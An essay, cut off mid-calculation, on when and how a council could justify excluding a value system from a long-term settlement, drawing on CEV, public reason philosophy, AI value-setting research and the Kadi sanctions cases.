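# Public reasons, adversarial challenge and standards of proof for excluding a value system

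## What it means to declare a value system intolerable

A value system is a connected set of beliefs about what is good, right or worth bringing about. People, churches, political movements and other agents can hold one. Most people live among value systems they reject, and expect to go on doing so. Exclusion is a harsher response, a decision to deny a value system any share, voice or protection in a settlement, whatever its holders offer. A settlement here means any lasting arrangement by which parties with different values divide resources, territory or power.

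Exclusion is easily confused with milder responses. People who disagree with a value system think it false, and can say so without affecting its holders' property or votes. Holders who are outvoted lose one decision but can still vote on the next. Criminal punishment is closer to exclusion, since prisoners lose liberties, but a court punishes someone for an act, the sentence usually ends, and the prisoner may keep his beliefs. Exclusion applies even to people who have done nothing, because it is based on what they hold to be good. It also differs from refusing a bargain, because a party that refuses one offer can accept a better one later, while exclusion applies "whatever its holders offer."

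### Sharing the future by trade

The question arises in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. In it, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill consider how people with rival values might share the long-term future. They start from a premise they defend elsewhere, that only a narrow range of possible futures would capture most of the value that could exist. Humanity might reach one of those futures if nearly everyone came to the right moral view and acted on it, but they think this unlikely. They argue that people agree today about health and wealth largely because both help with almost any goal. Once technology lets each group pursue exactly what it wants for its own sake, a life built for pleasure and a life built for satisfied preferences will look less and less alike.

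So they put more hope in trade. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia, while a small group are total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of wellbeing. The majority could have the Milky Way and the utilitarians every other reachable galaxy, and each side would get nearly the best future it can imagine. Sometimes the same resources can serve two views. For example, people who care only about bliss and those who care mainly about wisdom might agree on a society of blissful and wise beings. The people with the right values could be a small minority, as few as one in a million in the essay's account, and still get much of what matters to them.

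The people who write about all this know it is speculative. The forum essay *Stratified Utopia* describes a cosmos in layers, each serving different values, and gives something like it a likelihood of about 5%. In MacAskill's summary of the joint essay, trade is the most likely way to get close to the best future, but his best guess is that the future, if humanity survives, will be worth only 5–10% of what it could be.

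One reason for the low figure is threats. Say Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't care about them at all. Alice can commit to mistreating large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources. Whether or not he does, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her. If some threats fail and people like Alice carry them out, the damage can be far out of proportion to the resources involved, because on many moral views bads weigh more than goods, and some bads take fewer resources to produce. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people with the right values may be the least willing to threaten anyone, and so could lose most of what they have to extortion. They conclude that it is worth trying hard to prevent value-destroying threats, even if that means giving up other things of value. They also admit that they haven't looked into the matter closely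 and that little has been published on it, partly because learning about threats can make them more likely.

This is the strongest case for excluding somebody, but it is less clearly a case for excluding a value system. Alice hurts Bob through a tactic that the holders of almost any view could use, and a rule against threats would deal with her without anyone having to judge her values. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt, though, that a legal system able to stop such threats reliably would be stable and acceptable to all sides. If it isn't, people will be tempted to exclude views whose holders seem likely to make threats. A harder case is a value system that treats the misery of others as a goal in itself, because its holders would do the harm with their own share and need not threaten anyone.

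### The case for counting everyone

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), an early theorist of AI safety, asked what a superintelligent machine should aim at if its builders could give it any goal. He proposed that it work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and that it act where those wishes agree. He argued for including the wishes of every living person and giving the programmers, whom he calls "ordinary shmucks", no larger vote than anyone else.

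Yudkowsky's main argument is a thought experiment in which brilliant al-Qaeda programmers are about to build the first such machine and sincerely fear ruining the future. An outsider who advised them to use his own values would be ignored. The programmers would likewise be ignored if they told an atheistic American Jew in their position to implement the Qur'an. The advice each side could give the other and hope to see followed is to distrust one's present self and include the whole world. Yudkowsky follows this advice himself. He rejects giving more weight to the wise and the kind, because whoever defined wisdom and kindness would be taking over the world by proxy. He also refuses to write in a list of inalienable rights, because he says that if he listed ten, he would get at least three wrong.

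The argument works only on people who already suspect that they may be mistaken, and Yudkowsky stipulates that his terrorists do. It also has an awkward consequence, which he acknowledges. If 80% of humanity turn out to be selfish even after all that reflection, they might vote to let anyone with computing power create innocent beings and torture them, or to disenfranchise the other 20%. He calls this "a real possibility" and still refuses to adjust the process to prevent it. He does allow the process to be stopped. A "Last Judge" could look at the outcome and answer yes or no, and the builders may always decline to go ahead. He describes this as allowing off switches but not steering wheels. Exclusion is steering by that test, since it changes who counts and then lets the process run.

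Nearly twenty years later he conceded a sharper problem. In a note of 2023 on Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a wiki page on the same proposal, he credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting a flaw in one way of counting everyone. Under that rule the parties bargain, and if they fail to agree, a lottery makes one of them dictator. Now let 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everybody else, and let hell be 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Score heaven as +1, hell as −100 and an empty future as 0. If every other winner of the lottery would create heaven, the lottery is worth

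0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

to the remaining 99%. They would do slightly better to hand over the whole future in return for a promise of no harm. So 1% of the population could take everything without telling a single lie about what they want.

Neither Yudkowsky nor Cederborg concludes there that some value systems must be excluded, although the argument seems to prove it. Yudkowsky proposes dropping the lottery as the starting point for bargaining. Cederborg's post, *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, proposes giving each person meaningful influence over the adoption of any preference that refers to her. Under that rule, the 1% keep their place and their share, and lose only the power to decide what happens to other people. Anyone who proposes excluding a value system must therefore first explain why limiting what its holders may do to others would not be enough.

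The Arbital page does contain one exclusion, as a fallback in case the majority is selfish. The machine first works out what everyone would want, then uses the considered wishes of the project's contributors only to accept or reject that result. If the result is rejected, the machine repeats the calculation without those parts of anyone's decision-making that, given unchecked power, would act without any concern for others. If the new result is also rejected, the machine shuts down. The justification is that a person who thinks it fine to act unilaterally has no grounds to complain when others do it to him.

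This exclusion is narrow because it fixes its ground in advance and removes parts of people's reasoning without excluding the people themselves. But the voters are the project's own contributors, weighted by how much they contributed, and nobody argues for what the machine discards. To prevent a self-serving vote, the designers would delete from the contributors' simulated reasoning any thought that the fallback might suit them better, leaving only the question of whether the first result is too horrible to allow. That works on simulated voters, but a real committee can't delete its own strategic thoughts and has to rely on procedure.

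### Two ways of being wrong

A body that decides on exclusions can exclude a value system that deserved admission (wrongful exclusion) or admit one that deserved exclusion (wrongful admission). How much proof to demand depends heavily on how the harms of these two mistakes compare, but the harms differ in kind as well as in size.

Wrongly excluding a value system tends to be harder to notice than wrongly admitting one. If the holders of an admitted view start building hells, somebody notices, though perhaps too late. After a wrongful exclusion, the people who would complain have no voice left, and nobody misses goods that never come to exist. Moorhouse and MacAskill also worry that, under majority rule, most people could ban things they care little about but a minority values highly. MacAskill compares this to the criminalisation of MDMA and psychedelic drugs in most rich countries, which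 a hedonist might regard as a ban on the best goods money can buy. The loss can also be needless, because some views need very little to be almost fully satisfied, so excluding them frees up very few resources.

Strong feeling is a poor guide to whether we are about to condemn something acceptable or tolerate something intolerable. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 looking at America in 2000. Even most abolitionists, he thinks, would have recoiled from interracial marriage, while slavery had long seemed normal to many people. A panel of that time, asked which values were intolerable, could easily have condemned interracial marriage and accepted slavery.

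Those who exclude a value system also often stand to gain from doing so. If four parties share a resource equally and three of them declare the fourth intolerable, each of the three goes from 25% to 33⅓%. This can happen without anyone lying, if they look less hard for reasons against exclusion. The temptation will also be stronger with some rivals than with others. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that two groups devoted to worshipping different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. A party loses least by excluding the rival it has least to trade with, which may well be a group with very similar aims but a different god.

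Even an honest mistake in excluding a value system is serious, because exclusion makes the mistake harder to correct by removing the people with the most reason to ask for a review. If the settlement is also meant to last for a very long time, a wrong decision by an interested party may never be corrected.

### A check in five stages

Neither the Forethought essay nor Yudkowsky's proposes a procedure for such decisions, although Moorhouse and MacAskill do remark that some ways of deciding together draw out good reasons while others reward people for signalling loyalty to their group. One possible check borrows its parts from courts and public administration:

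1. Notice. The party that wants the exclusion tells the holders, and anyone who might speak for them, which value system it means and what they stand to lose.
2. Published reasons. It issues a statement of reasons, a document that sets out the grounds and facts on which the exclusion rests. The grounds have to be public reasons, which means reasons that people with different reasonable outlooks could accept. (Much hangs on "reasonable".)
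3. Challenge. Someone whose task is to oppose the exclusion tests those grounds in front of a decision-maker who is separate from both sides.
4. Decision under a standard of proof. The decision-maker asks whether the claims are probable enough to act on, against a threshold fixed beforehand.
5. Review. At a later date somebody looks at the decision again, with the power to reverse it.

The *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* describes two value systems. The "humanity forever" view holds that a great future has to be recognisably human in its values, while the "worthy successor" view holds that it has to be radically different from humanity today, perhaps with different kinds of beings in charge. Suppose a council that holds the first view wants to exclude the second. Its members might write that a future run by successors would contain nothing that matters, but that only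 restates their own view, and the second stage should reject it. Or they might make the factual claim that the other side plans to replace living people without their consent. An opponent can then ask for the evidence, whether it concerns everyone who holds the view or only a few, and whether a ban on replacing people against their will would be enough without excluding the whole value system.

Yudkowsky's suspicion also applies to the procedure. Whoever picks the opponent, sets the threshold and decides what counts as a reason has more say than anyone else. The five stages don't remove that influence, though they may make its use easier to see. It is also unclear whether they can bind a decision-maker powerful enough to ignore them.

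### What institutions have judged instead

No court or committee has decided exactly this question. The institutions with a long record of condemning things have judged what is easier to identify than a value system. The Catholic Church's Index of forbidden books dealt with texts. Constitutional courts that ban parties look at a party's political programme, meaning what it intends to do with power. Governments ban organisations as terrorist mainly for their conduct, and sanctions committees list individuals, often for their links to a group already listed.

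A text, a programme, conduct and a link to a movement are all evidence about a value system, but none of them is the value system itself. The al-Qaeda of Yudkowsky's thought experiment shows how much the four can differ. If the text is what is declared intolerable, that text is presumably the Qur'an, and the declaration condemns about a quarter of the world, nearly all of whom read the book differently. (One of his imagined terrorists worries that a stranger might interpret it wrongly.) A programme is closer to the movement's actual values, but movements write programmes for an audience and may hide the worst or exaggerate it. Conduct is the firmest evidence of the four, but it shows only what some members did, not whether their values required it or whether others with the same values would refuse. A link is the weakest evidence, because even a man who rented a flat to a member has one,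 and he may share none of the beliefs.

A community can also abandon values that its texts and past acts still record. Moorhouse and MacAskill recall that polygamy was a defining and religiously endorsed practice of the Mormon Church in the nineteenth century. The US federal government put the Church under intense pressure to end it, and in 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation that prohibited plural marriage. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. A decision in 1880 to exclude the Church permanently could have rested on accurate evidence from scripture, doctrine and conduct, yet it would have shut out a community that gave up polygamy ten years later.

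## Which grounds may count

Two councils can agree about what a value system contains and still disagree about whether to exclude it. A devout council and an atheist council may both understand a rival scripture accurately, yet the first may judge it blasphemous and the second a harmless mistake. Anyone who proposes an exclusion therefore needs a ground that people outside their own group also recognize as a reason. Political philosophers use the term "public reason" when they discuss which grounds meet this requirement.

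According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*, a rule satisfies public reason if the people who have to live under it could accept the case for it, were they somewhat better informed and more careful than they are. They need not have actually agreed to the rule, and a correct argument for it is not enough if they could not accept that argument. Philosophers disagree about how much better informed and more careful we should imagine these people to be, and most of the difficulty with exclusions comes from this disagreement.

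### Rawls and Forst

John Rawls, the American philosopher who gave public reason its most influential form, started from the observation that people who think freely end up with different religions and philosophies, which he called reasonable pluralism. Gerald Gaus, a critic of Rawls with a rival theory, sums up the consequence in *Reasonable Pluralism and the Domain of the Political*: to unite a modern society around one religion or philosophy, the state would have to suppress the others.

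Rawls attributed the disagreement to what he called the burdens of judgement. Evidence is often complex and conflicting. People give the same considerations different weights, their concepts are vague at the edges, and their whole experience of life shapes how they read the evidence. Considerations on both sides are often hard to weigh against each other, and no institution has room for every value. A person who accepts this explanation can think her neighbour's religion mistaken without concluding that the neighbour is stupid or wicked.

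For Rawls, reasonable people accept the burdens of judgement and meet a condition of reciprocity, which means they offer others fair terms of cooperation and keep to them as long as the others do. They justify basic rules by values like equal basic liberties and equality of opportunity, not by scripture or a contested philosophy, and for their facts they rely on "plain truths now widely accepted" and uncontroversial science. Rawls applied these limits only to constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice, but exclusion falls within that range because it decides who has a voice and who gets resources. The limits apply to secular doctrines such as utilitarianism as well as religious ones, so a council of utilitarians couldn't exclude a church on the ground that using galaxies for worship wastes them.

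Rainer Forst, a German political philosopher, derives a similar filter from one premise, that every person has a right to reasons for the norms that bind them. In *The Right to Justification* he draws two requirements from it. Under reciprocity, people may not claim what they refuse to others, or assume that others share their interests or their view of the truth. Under generality, reasons must be ones that everyone affected could share, so nobody may leave out an inconvenient group's objections. A ground fails if someone affected can reject it without violating either requirement.

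### Shared reasons or each person's own

Suppose Albert and Betty belong to different religions, and each supports a rule because their own religion teaches it. Philosophers of public reason disagree about whether that is enough to justify the rule.

On Jonathan Quong's consensus view, two people may rely on different reasons, but each must be able to recognise the other's reasons as valid. In *Public Reason, Non-Public Reasons, and the Accessibility Requirement*, Tyndal (2019) finds that Quong's model requires people to use only public reasons, and that those reasons must be accessible by standards of evaluation that everyone shares.

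Gaus defends the opposite view, convergence, which holds that a rule is justified if each person has sufficient reason of their own to accept it. Kevin Vallier also defends convergence in *Convergence and Consensus in Public Reason*, arguing that a demand for shared reasons discriminates against many communities of faith. Quong replies that convergence depends on a disputed theory about reasons. If Betty's reason for accepting a rule comes from a doctrine Albert rejects, he can sincerely think the rule is justified for her only if he believes that the doctrine can still give her a good reason.

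The two camps also differ about whose acceptance is necessary, and this difference matters more for exclusion. Rawls and Quong count only people who already see citizens as free and equal. Gaus counts everyone, but imagines each person holding the beliefs they would reach after a "respectable amount" of good reasoning from their own starting point. His public is therefore far more diverse.

Suppose three faiths each consider a fourth blasphemous on the authority of their own scripture. Consensus blocks the fourth's exclusion because none of the scriptures is a shared reason. Under convergence, its own scripture gives each of the three a sufficient reason to support the exclusion. The fourth is safe only because its members also belong to the public and have no reason to agree. If they were no longer counted as part of the public, the exclusion would go through.

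### Three grounds put to the tests

Rawls, Quong, Forst and Gaus would all reject "its theology is false" as a ground for exclusion. Rawls and Quong would set the claim aside even if it were true, because the burdens of judgement explain how a careful person could believe the theology. The claim fails Forst's reciprocity test because those who use it expect others to be bound by a truth they reject, but would not accept the same argument used against them. For Gaus, it fails because people who believe the theology have no reason to accept it.

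Leaving out a theological ground can lead to error. If sinners go to hell, political principles that ignore hell may be badly wrong. Defenders of public reason reply that judges refuse hearsay and don't compel spouses to testify against each other, and nobody concludes that those judges have stopped caring about the truth. The comparison seems right for judges who are fallible and may benefit from the verdict. But it means accepting that some value systems will be wrongly admitted, because their theology is dangerous in a way that only another theology could show.

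"It wants others to suffer" is a much better ground for exclusion, because it appeals to a value that nearly everyone can share. Quong, following the philosopher Joshua Cohen, finds it plausible that rules against harming innocent people without their consent can be justified to anyone with a minimal commitment to freedom and equality. The ground also passes Forst's tests, because the intended victims can object to being tormented without claiming anything they deny to others, while the tormentor usually wants to be spared the treatment he would inflict on them.

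Worded that way, though, the ground covers too many people. Many believers think that God justly punishes the damned, and in some sense want this to happen, but would never hurt anyone themselves. A better ground is that the value system directs its holders to inflict suffering.

It is also unclear who the "others" are. If they are animals, or beings whom the holders would create, public reason may give no answer, since critics say it cannot settle questions about the treatment of animals or justice for future generations. Some of its defenders, including Micah Schwartzman and Andrew Williams, say that even then people should postpone the decision, find an accommodation or draw lots rather than fall back on private convictions. For a contested value system, postponement and accommodation both mean leaving it in for now, perhaps with limits on what its holders may do.

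Gaus's account gives a stranger result. A sincere sadist who has reasoned a respectable amount may still be a sadist, and the council owes him a justification too. He probably has reason to accept a general ban on torment, since otherwise somebody might torment him, and Gaus thinks many rules pass because people would prefer them to anarchy. But exclusion leaves him with no share, voice or protection, and it is hard to see why he would prefer that to having no settlement at all. So convergence supports the ban but not the exclusion. (If he is strong enough to fear nobody, even the ban may fail. Critics of Gaus worry for this kind of reason that his public is too diverse to agree on acceptable rules.)

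The ground "It will use its share to threaten others" has the widest appeal of the three, because anyone can be threatened, including the people accused of planning a threat. Under convergence, even they have reason to want a rule against extortion. Forst's reciprocity test also requires the rule to cover threats by the majority.

The weak point of this ground is that it relies on a prediction. Rawls tells citizens not to rely on elaborate economic theories that are in dispute. By that standard, a record of past threats would count, but a forecast from a contested model of bargaining probably wouldn't. Even a sound forecast supports only a rule against threats, rather than exclusion, unless the council can also show that nobody could enforce such a rule.

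Both surviving grounds therefore support restrictions before they support exclusion. A constitution can specify such grounds in advance, as Germany's does for political parties, which at least prevents a council from inventing one to use against a particular rival.

### Who is owed a justification

A council that can't prove any acceptable ground for excluding a value system can still exclude it by declaring its holders unreasonable. Rawls requires justification only to reasonable people, who by definition accept reciprocity and the burdens of judgement. Once the holders are declared unreasonable, their objections stop counting. If everyone whose objections still count agrees, the exclusion passes without the council having to show what the holders would do with their share.

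The fact that a principle meets its own standard proves little, as an example from the philosopher David Estlund shows. Suppose a principle says that moral principles are valid only when Albert endorses them, and Albert endorses it. The principle then meets its own standard, but people other than Albert still have no reason to care about it.

Rawls's own remarks don't remove the worry. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls (1997) calls doctrines unreasonable if they reject reciprocity. He acknowledges that every society contains unreasonable doctrines, and says that his theory doesn't engage with people who see politics as a relation of "friend or foe". In *Political Liberalism* he had written that doctrines which reject democratic freedoms give us "the practical task of containing them—like war and disease". The comparison is alarming because it suggests that a doctrine can be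 contained without hearing from the people who hold it.

Rawls would contain unreasonable doctrines to stop them from overturning political justice, which is a weaker measure than excluding them. Someone can check whether a doctrine is close to doing that. A sect with forty quiet members isn't, however unreasonable its creed. Rawls gives little guidance on how to contain the dangerous doctrines, and it is tempting to go beyond containment. *In Search of a Stable Consensus* proposes a repair to his account of how a just society stays stable, but concedes that even the repaired version is fragile when unreasonable people are present.

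Quong describes another reply, in which "unreasonable" is a technical term for people whose acceptance isn't needed to justify a law. Being unreasonable in this sense need not affect anyone's moral or political rights. A racist's dislike of a law against discrimination doesn't make the law illegitimate, but he keeps his vote and his house. This reply works well for ordinary laws. It works for exclusion only if the council never treats unreasonableness as a ground, because exclusion takes away the rights that the reply lets unreasonable people keep.

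Forst's approach avoids more of the circularity, because one can apply his tests to each objection without judging the objector's character. Suppose a sadist complains that the settlement stops him tormenting people. The complaint fails, because he demands a power over others that he wouldn't grant them over himself. But if he complains that the council has misread his beliefs, or that a ban on torment would have been enough, the council has to answer him, because anyone could make those objections.

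Chantal Mouffe, a Belgian theorist of democracy, raises a more basic objection in *The Democratic Paradox* (2000). She argues that the line between reasonable and unreasonable is a political frontier between liberals and their opponents, which Rawls wrongly presents as a moral requirement. She doesn't object to having frontiers, because she thinks every democracy needs some. The best response is probably to concede her point. Estlund accepts that public reason has to rest on some claim that its defenders present as true. A council that follows him would state openly that it holds persons to be free and equal, and would argue for that view against people who deny it instead of disqualifying them for denying it.

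The legal philosopher Joseph Raz criticized "epistemic abstinence", his term for refusing to claim that one's political principles are true. He asked why anyone should put merely reasonable principles ahead of what they believe to be true. Quong answers that a theory of justification needn't supply that motive and can leave it to each person. That may be good philosophy, but it gives a council that believes souls are at stake no reason to hold back.

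Raz also doubted that there is any stable position between actual agreement and correctness. If we imagine people reasoning only slightly better than they do, some may still not accept rules against racial discrimination. If we imagine them reasoning much better, "acceptable to reasonable people" comes to mean "right", and acceptance adds nothing. Some defenders of public reason reply that it was never meant as a weak form of consent. That reply is consistent, but a council that uses it can't also claim that the people it excludes have in some sense agreed.

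Steven Wall, another critic, argues that public reason is self-defeating because people reasonably reject the principle, which therefore fails its own test. The usual defence is that stating a condition on the use of power isn't itself a use of power, and so needs no justification. This defence holds as long as the condition restrains the council. It fails once the council uses the condition to strike out an objection from the people it wants to exclude, because the council is then exercising power over them.

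This suggests that only those who propose an exclusion should have to give public reasons. Those who hold the value system should be free to answer with any reasons they have, including scripture. Convergence theorists already welcome religious reasons in public argument, and a consensus theorist could accept this arrangement too, because only the exclusion needs to be justified.

Wall separately argues that convergence views either risk defeating themselves or become authoritarian. *Convergence liberalism and the problem of disagreement concerning public justification* answers that we should follow the correct view of public justification even when some citizens don't think the resulting laws are publicly justified. That keeps the theory consistent, but it means that people who are about to lose everything are again judged by someone else's standard.

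### Values built into machines

Similar disputes have arisen over software that makes decisions about people. In 2018 Reuben Binns, who studies the ethics of computing, proposed settling them by public reason. Suppose a bank's scoring system refuses a customer a loan. The bank explains how the system works, but she distrusts the method, or thinks it unfair to judge her by the behaviour of strangers. If the bank's standards always decide the matter, its explanation is only a formality. But always deferring to the customer's standards would let her veto even an accurate and fair system. Binns argues that the bank must defend the system by standards of evidence and ethics that all reasonable people could accept.

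Binns applies the filter to complaints as well. A tenant whom landlords used to favour for his religion has no case when a new system treats everyone alike. This makes Binns stricter with objectors than a one-way filter would be, but the tenant in his example loses only a privilege and can still rent on the same terms as other people.

Benton (2022), in *Why Moral Agreement is Not Enough to Address Algorithmic Structural Bias*, objects that the shared morality behind public reason may itself be biased. She argues that values like toleration and freedom of conscience aren't neutral, because only liberal versions of a religion can flourish under them. Her example is a social media user who writes that Allah is the only God and all others are false. A platform might read this as an expression of personal faith or as a radical claim that leaves no room for other people's faiths. Removing the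 post might protect liberty, or it might create a bias that later generations will recognise.

Benton goes too far when she says that citizens of a liberal society must concede that there are many moral truths. Rawls asks believers not to impose their truth by law, and they can comply while remaining sure that everyone else is wrong. A council could easily make the same mistake as Benton and exclude people for certainty alone. Her remedy is for each generation to audit its own moral norms. That would suit Yudkowsky's example of Americans in 1800, who were used to slavery, but she leaves the method for later work, and the auditors will have blind spots too.

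She also points out that public reason can't settle anything between countries that don't share liberal values. The same limit applies to a settlement between rivals. Rawls designed his account for a well-ordered democracy, where citizens already accept some liberal idea of justice. Groups that divide the far future among themselves may not share such an idea.

Researchers have more recently asked who has the authority to choose an AI system's values. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) write that developers mostly train their systems to follow company policies or satisfy individual users, and that the choice of principles is often opaque, with little public input. They propose law as a better source of values because democracies ideally make it through open and accountable processes, but they call it a lower bound, not a complete answer. Law has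 the weakness that Benton finds in shared morality, since legislatures have written plenty of prejudice into it. Somebody must also decide which country's law applies.

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) considers power legitimate when the people under it widely believe it is exercised rightfully. A system can perform well and still lack legitimacy, as social media companies found when they widened access to speech and then faced a revolt over who had put them in charge. Abiri recommends that public institutions, rather than firms, adopt the rules that bind important AI models. The rules would state purposes and "exclusion zones" and give reasons for them, and the public could amend them. He sets out three principles. Integration means making rules in places that people already regard as authoritative, familiarity means giving reasons in forms people know how to read, and contestation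 means that people can get an impartial review of a decision.

This test differs from Rawls's, and an exclusion could pass one and fail the other. Abiri himself reports a survey finding by Fu, Xu and Zhang that legal form alone, without rights guarantees or independent courts, made policies, even the censorship of online speech, seem more legitimate to respondents in China. Signs of fair procedure had a larger effect. Public acceptance of an exclusion is therefore poor evidence that its ground was good, because legal form alone can produce some of that acceptance.

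Unlike Rawls's test, Abiri's covers whether the people bound by a decision will in fact tolerate it. His proposals depend on institutions that a particular public already trusts. He doubts that a single global arrangement would be recognized everywhere, and suggests common rules with local additions. Rivals negotiating over the long-term future would first have to find or build an institution that all of them accept as entitled to write the common rules.

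## The duty to publish reasons

Limiting the grounds for exclusion helps only if people outside the council can see which ground it used. A council that votes in private could exclude a church for blasphemy but claim that it feared threats, or give no reason at all. So the check requires the council to publish a statement of reasons.

Published reasons let the holders find out what the council holds against them and judge whether a challenge is worth bringing, and they give a reviewer something to test. Writing the reasons may also change the decision. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, describe the usual hope that judges will think harder and keep closer to the law if they have to write out their reasons and answer for them. A less obvious effect comes later, when whoever wrote a reason faces another case that it covers.

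### How a reason binds its author

Frederick Schauer, an American legal scholar, argued in *Giving Reasons* (1995) that the reason for a decision is more general than the decision itself, so giving it commits the decision-maker in later cases. A landlord who rejects an applicant without giving a reason can treat the next one however she likes. If she says that she doesn't let to people with dogs, she will have to explain why she later accepts her cousin, who has a dog.

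On the "humanity forever" view, a great future has to stay recognisably human in its values. Suppose a council of its supporters wants to exclude a sect that plans to engineer its descendants so that they can't help being devout. The council publishes its reason, which is that a value system is intolerable if it would fix the values of people not yet born and leave them no way to change their minds. This is a fairly good public reason because nobody needs a theology to accept it, and the sect's members would hardly want a rival faith to do the same to their grandchildren.

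A year later, somebody applies the same ground for exclusion to the council's own view. Keeping the future recognisably human for millions of years also means deciding what people not yet born may value, and stopping those who drift too far. The council can readmit the sect, exclude its own view, or narrow the ground, perhaps to values fixed by altering brains or genes. But that narrower ground would not exclude a later sect that got the same result through schools and laws. If the council narrows the ground to "fixing values for the sake of worship", it is again objecting to a theology. It might also reply that its own view allows plenty of change within human limits. That may be true, but then it has to say publicly how much.

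A council can weaken the commitment by saying that it took everything into account, since a reason made of twenty unweighted factors applies to almost no other case. It can also break the commitment if nobody has the power to enforce it. Sometimes the reason applies to too many cases. Sherwin writes, in a reply to a later article by Schauer, that modern judges admit they make law for future cases when they explain a decision, while research suggests that judges deciding a concrete dispute are prone to several kinds of bias. A council that words its reason with hell-builders in mind could easily write one that also covers peaceful believers in divine punishment.

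### What a statement has to contain

A usable statement of reasons has four parts, which the council in the example might fill in like this:

1. The criterion. This is the general ground, worded as it would apply to anybody, including the council.
2. The facts. The council names the text or plan in which the sect proposes to engineer its descendants, with a date, and says which branches of the sect accept it.
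3. The evidence for each fact, set out separately, so that a reader can see which facts have none.
4. The alternatives. The council explains why a ban on engineering descendants, which would leave the sect its share, would not be enough.

Biersteker and van den Herik (2026), in *Enhancing the Legitimacy of UN Security Council Sanctions*, ask for something close to the first three parts when the United Nations puts a person on a sanctions list. They want precise criteria, a detailed account of the reasons, clear standards of evidence and notice to the person. In a 2006 resolution, the Security Council had already told states that propose a name to supply specific information showing that the person meets the criteria, describe the kind of information and attach documents where they can.

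The resolution's list doesn't mention alternatives. This omission matters more for exclusion, which leaves its target with nothing, than for a freeze on someone's funds, which is temporary, at least on paper, and has exemptions for food, rent and medicine. Even the good grounds support restrictions before they support exclusion, so a statement of reasons that doesn't address alternatives justifies a restriction at most.

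### Seven years without a reason

The case that did most to establish this duty for sanctions began in October 2001, a month after the September 11 attacks. The US Treasury named Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a global terrorist. At the request of the United States, the Security Council's sanctions committee listed him on 17 October as an associate of Osama bin Laden and al-Qaeda, and the European Union froze his funds within days. The UN had listed its first individual only in April 2000. Biersteker and van den Herik quote a senior UN official as saying of those years that "no one thought about individual rights to due process at the outset".

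Kadi sued in December 2001. In 2005 the EU's lower court, now called the General Court, dismissed his case. The EU was carrying out a binding UN decision, and the judges thought they could test that decision only against the few rules of international law that allow no exceptions.

On 3 September 2008 the European Court of Justice overturned that ruling, in a judgment included in the programme of NYU Law School's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2008* (2008). The Court held that EU measures must respect fundamental rights even when they carry out a UN decision. The authorities must therefore tell a listed person the grounds, so that he can defend himself and decide whether to go to court, and so that the court can review the listing. They need not warn him before a first listing, because he could move his money, but they must give the grounds as soon as possible afterwards. The EU had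 given no evidence to Kadi or to the judges. The Court annulled the listing but kept it in force for up to three months so that the EU could repair the procedure, adding that the freeze might still prove justified.

On 21 October 2008 the chairman of the UN committee released a six-paragraph summary of reasons for listing Kadi. The European Commission sent it to him the next day and gave him until 10 November to comment. He replied with documents showing that Switzerland, Turkey and Albania had each dropped criminal inquiries into him, and he asked to see the evidence. The Commission had no evidence to show him because the committee had sent it only the summary. It relisted him on 28 November.

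The General Court annulled the relisting in 2010. The Commission, the EU's Council of ministers and the United Kingdom appealed with the support of thirteen other member states, but lost.

### Five reasons, none of them good enough

Under the final judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Yassin Abdullah Kadi, Re* (2013), judges ask of each reason separately whether it is detailed and specific enough to answer, and then whether the evidence supports it. The authority has to show that the reason is well founded; the listed person doesn't have to prove that it is unfounded. If the authority produces no evidence, the judges rely on the summary of reasons, the person's reply and the authority's response to that reply, and they disregard any reason that this material can't support. The listing stands if at least one supported reason is enough by itself to justify it.

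Only one of the reasons failed because it was too vague. The UN committee had alleged that Kadi owned firms in Albania that passed money to extremists or put them in charge of funds, and that some of the firms had capital from bin Laden. It didn't name the firms or the extremists, or say when any of this happened, so Kadi had nothing he could check.

The other allegations were specific enough. In one, the committee said that the Muwafaq Foundation, which Kadi admitted founding, had worked under an organisation co-founded by bin Laden and had joined al-Qaeda after June 2001. Kadi produced the foundation's charitable constitution, and papers to show that it had stopped operating by 1998 at the latest. The Commission answered that the foundation might still have joined al-Qaeda after ceasing its activities, but offered no evidence that it had.

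The committee also relied on a 1995 statement, attributed to the leader of an Islamist group, that the foundation had supported fighters in Bosnia. Kadi said he didn't know the man. Nobody gave the judges a way to check whether the man had made the statement or was credible.

Another reason given for listing Kadi was that he was a major shareholder in a Sarajevo bank where people "may have" planned an attack on a US facility. The General Court had thought this too vague. The higher court disagreed, because suspicion can be a reason for listing someone as long as the authority can then justify it. Kadi submitted auditors' reports that, by his reading, showed no sign of terrorist funding, and the Commission had no evidence to rebut them.

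The remaining allegation was partly true. In 1992, on the advice of an alleged al-Qaeda financier, Kadi had hired a man with alleged links to bin Laden to run the foundation's European offices. Kadi admitted hiring him and said he had no reason to suspect the man at the time. The judges thought the hiring might have been enough to list Kadi in 2002, but by 2008 it was sixteen years old and could no longer justify the freeze by itself. A council that relied on Mormon doctrine of 1880 would have had the same problem after the Church gave up polygamy.

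The General Court had faulted the Commission for withholding evidence. European Sanctions' *The ECJ’s judgment in Kadi II* (2013), a post on a specialist blog, stresses that the higher court annulled the listing on a different ground. The Commission couldn't disclose evidence it didn't have, but the court would not accept a reason without evidence to support it. This seems the right rule for a council that relies on an ally's intelligence. If the ally won't share the evidence for a reason, the council can't rely on that reason.

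The rule that one good reason is enough is harder to carry over. The judges based it on the preventive nature of the freeze, and for that purpose it makes sense, since a man who finances bombings is no less dangerous because four other allegations about him were wrong. But it also rewards a long list. Suppose a council publishes five false reasons, each sufficient if true, and each has an independent 20% chance of getting past the reviewer. The chance that at least one gets through is

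1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

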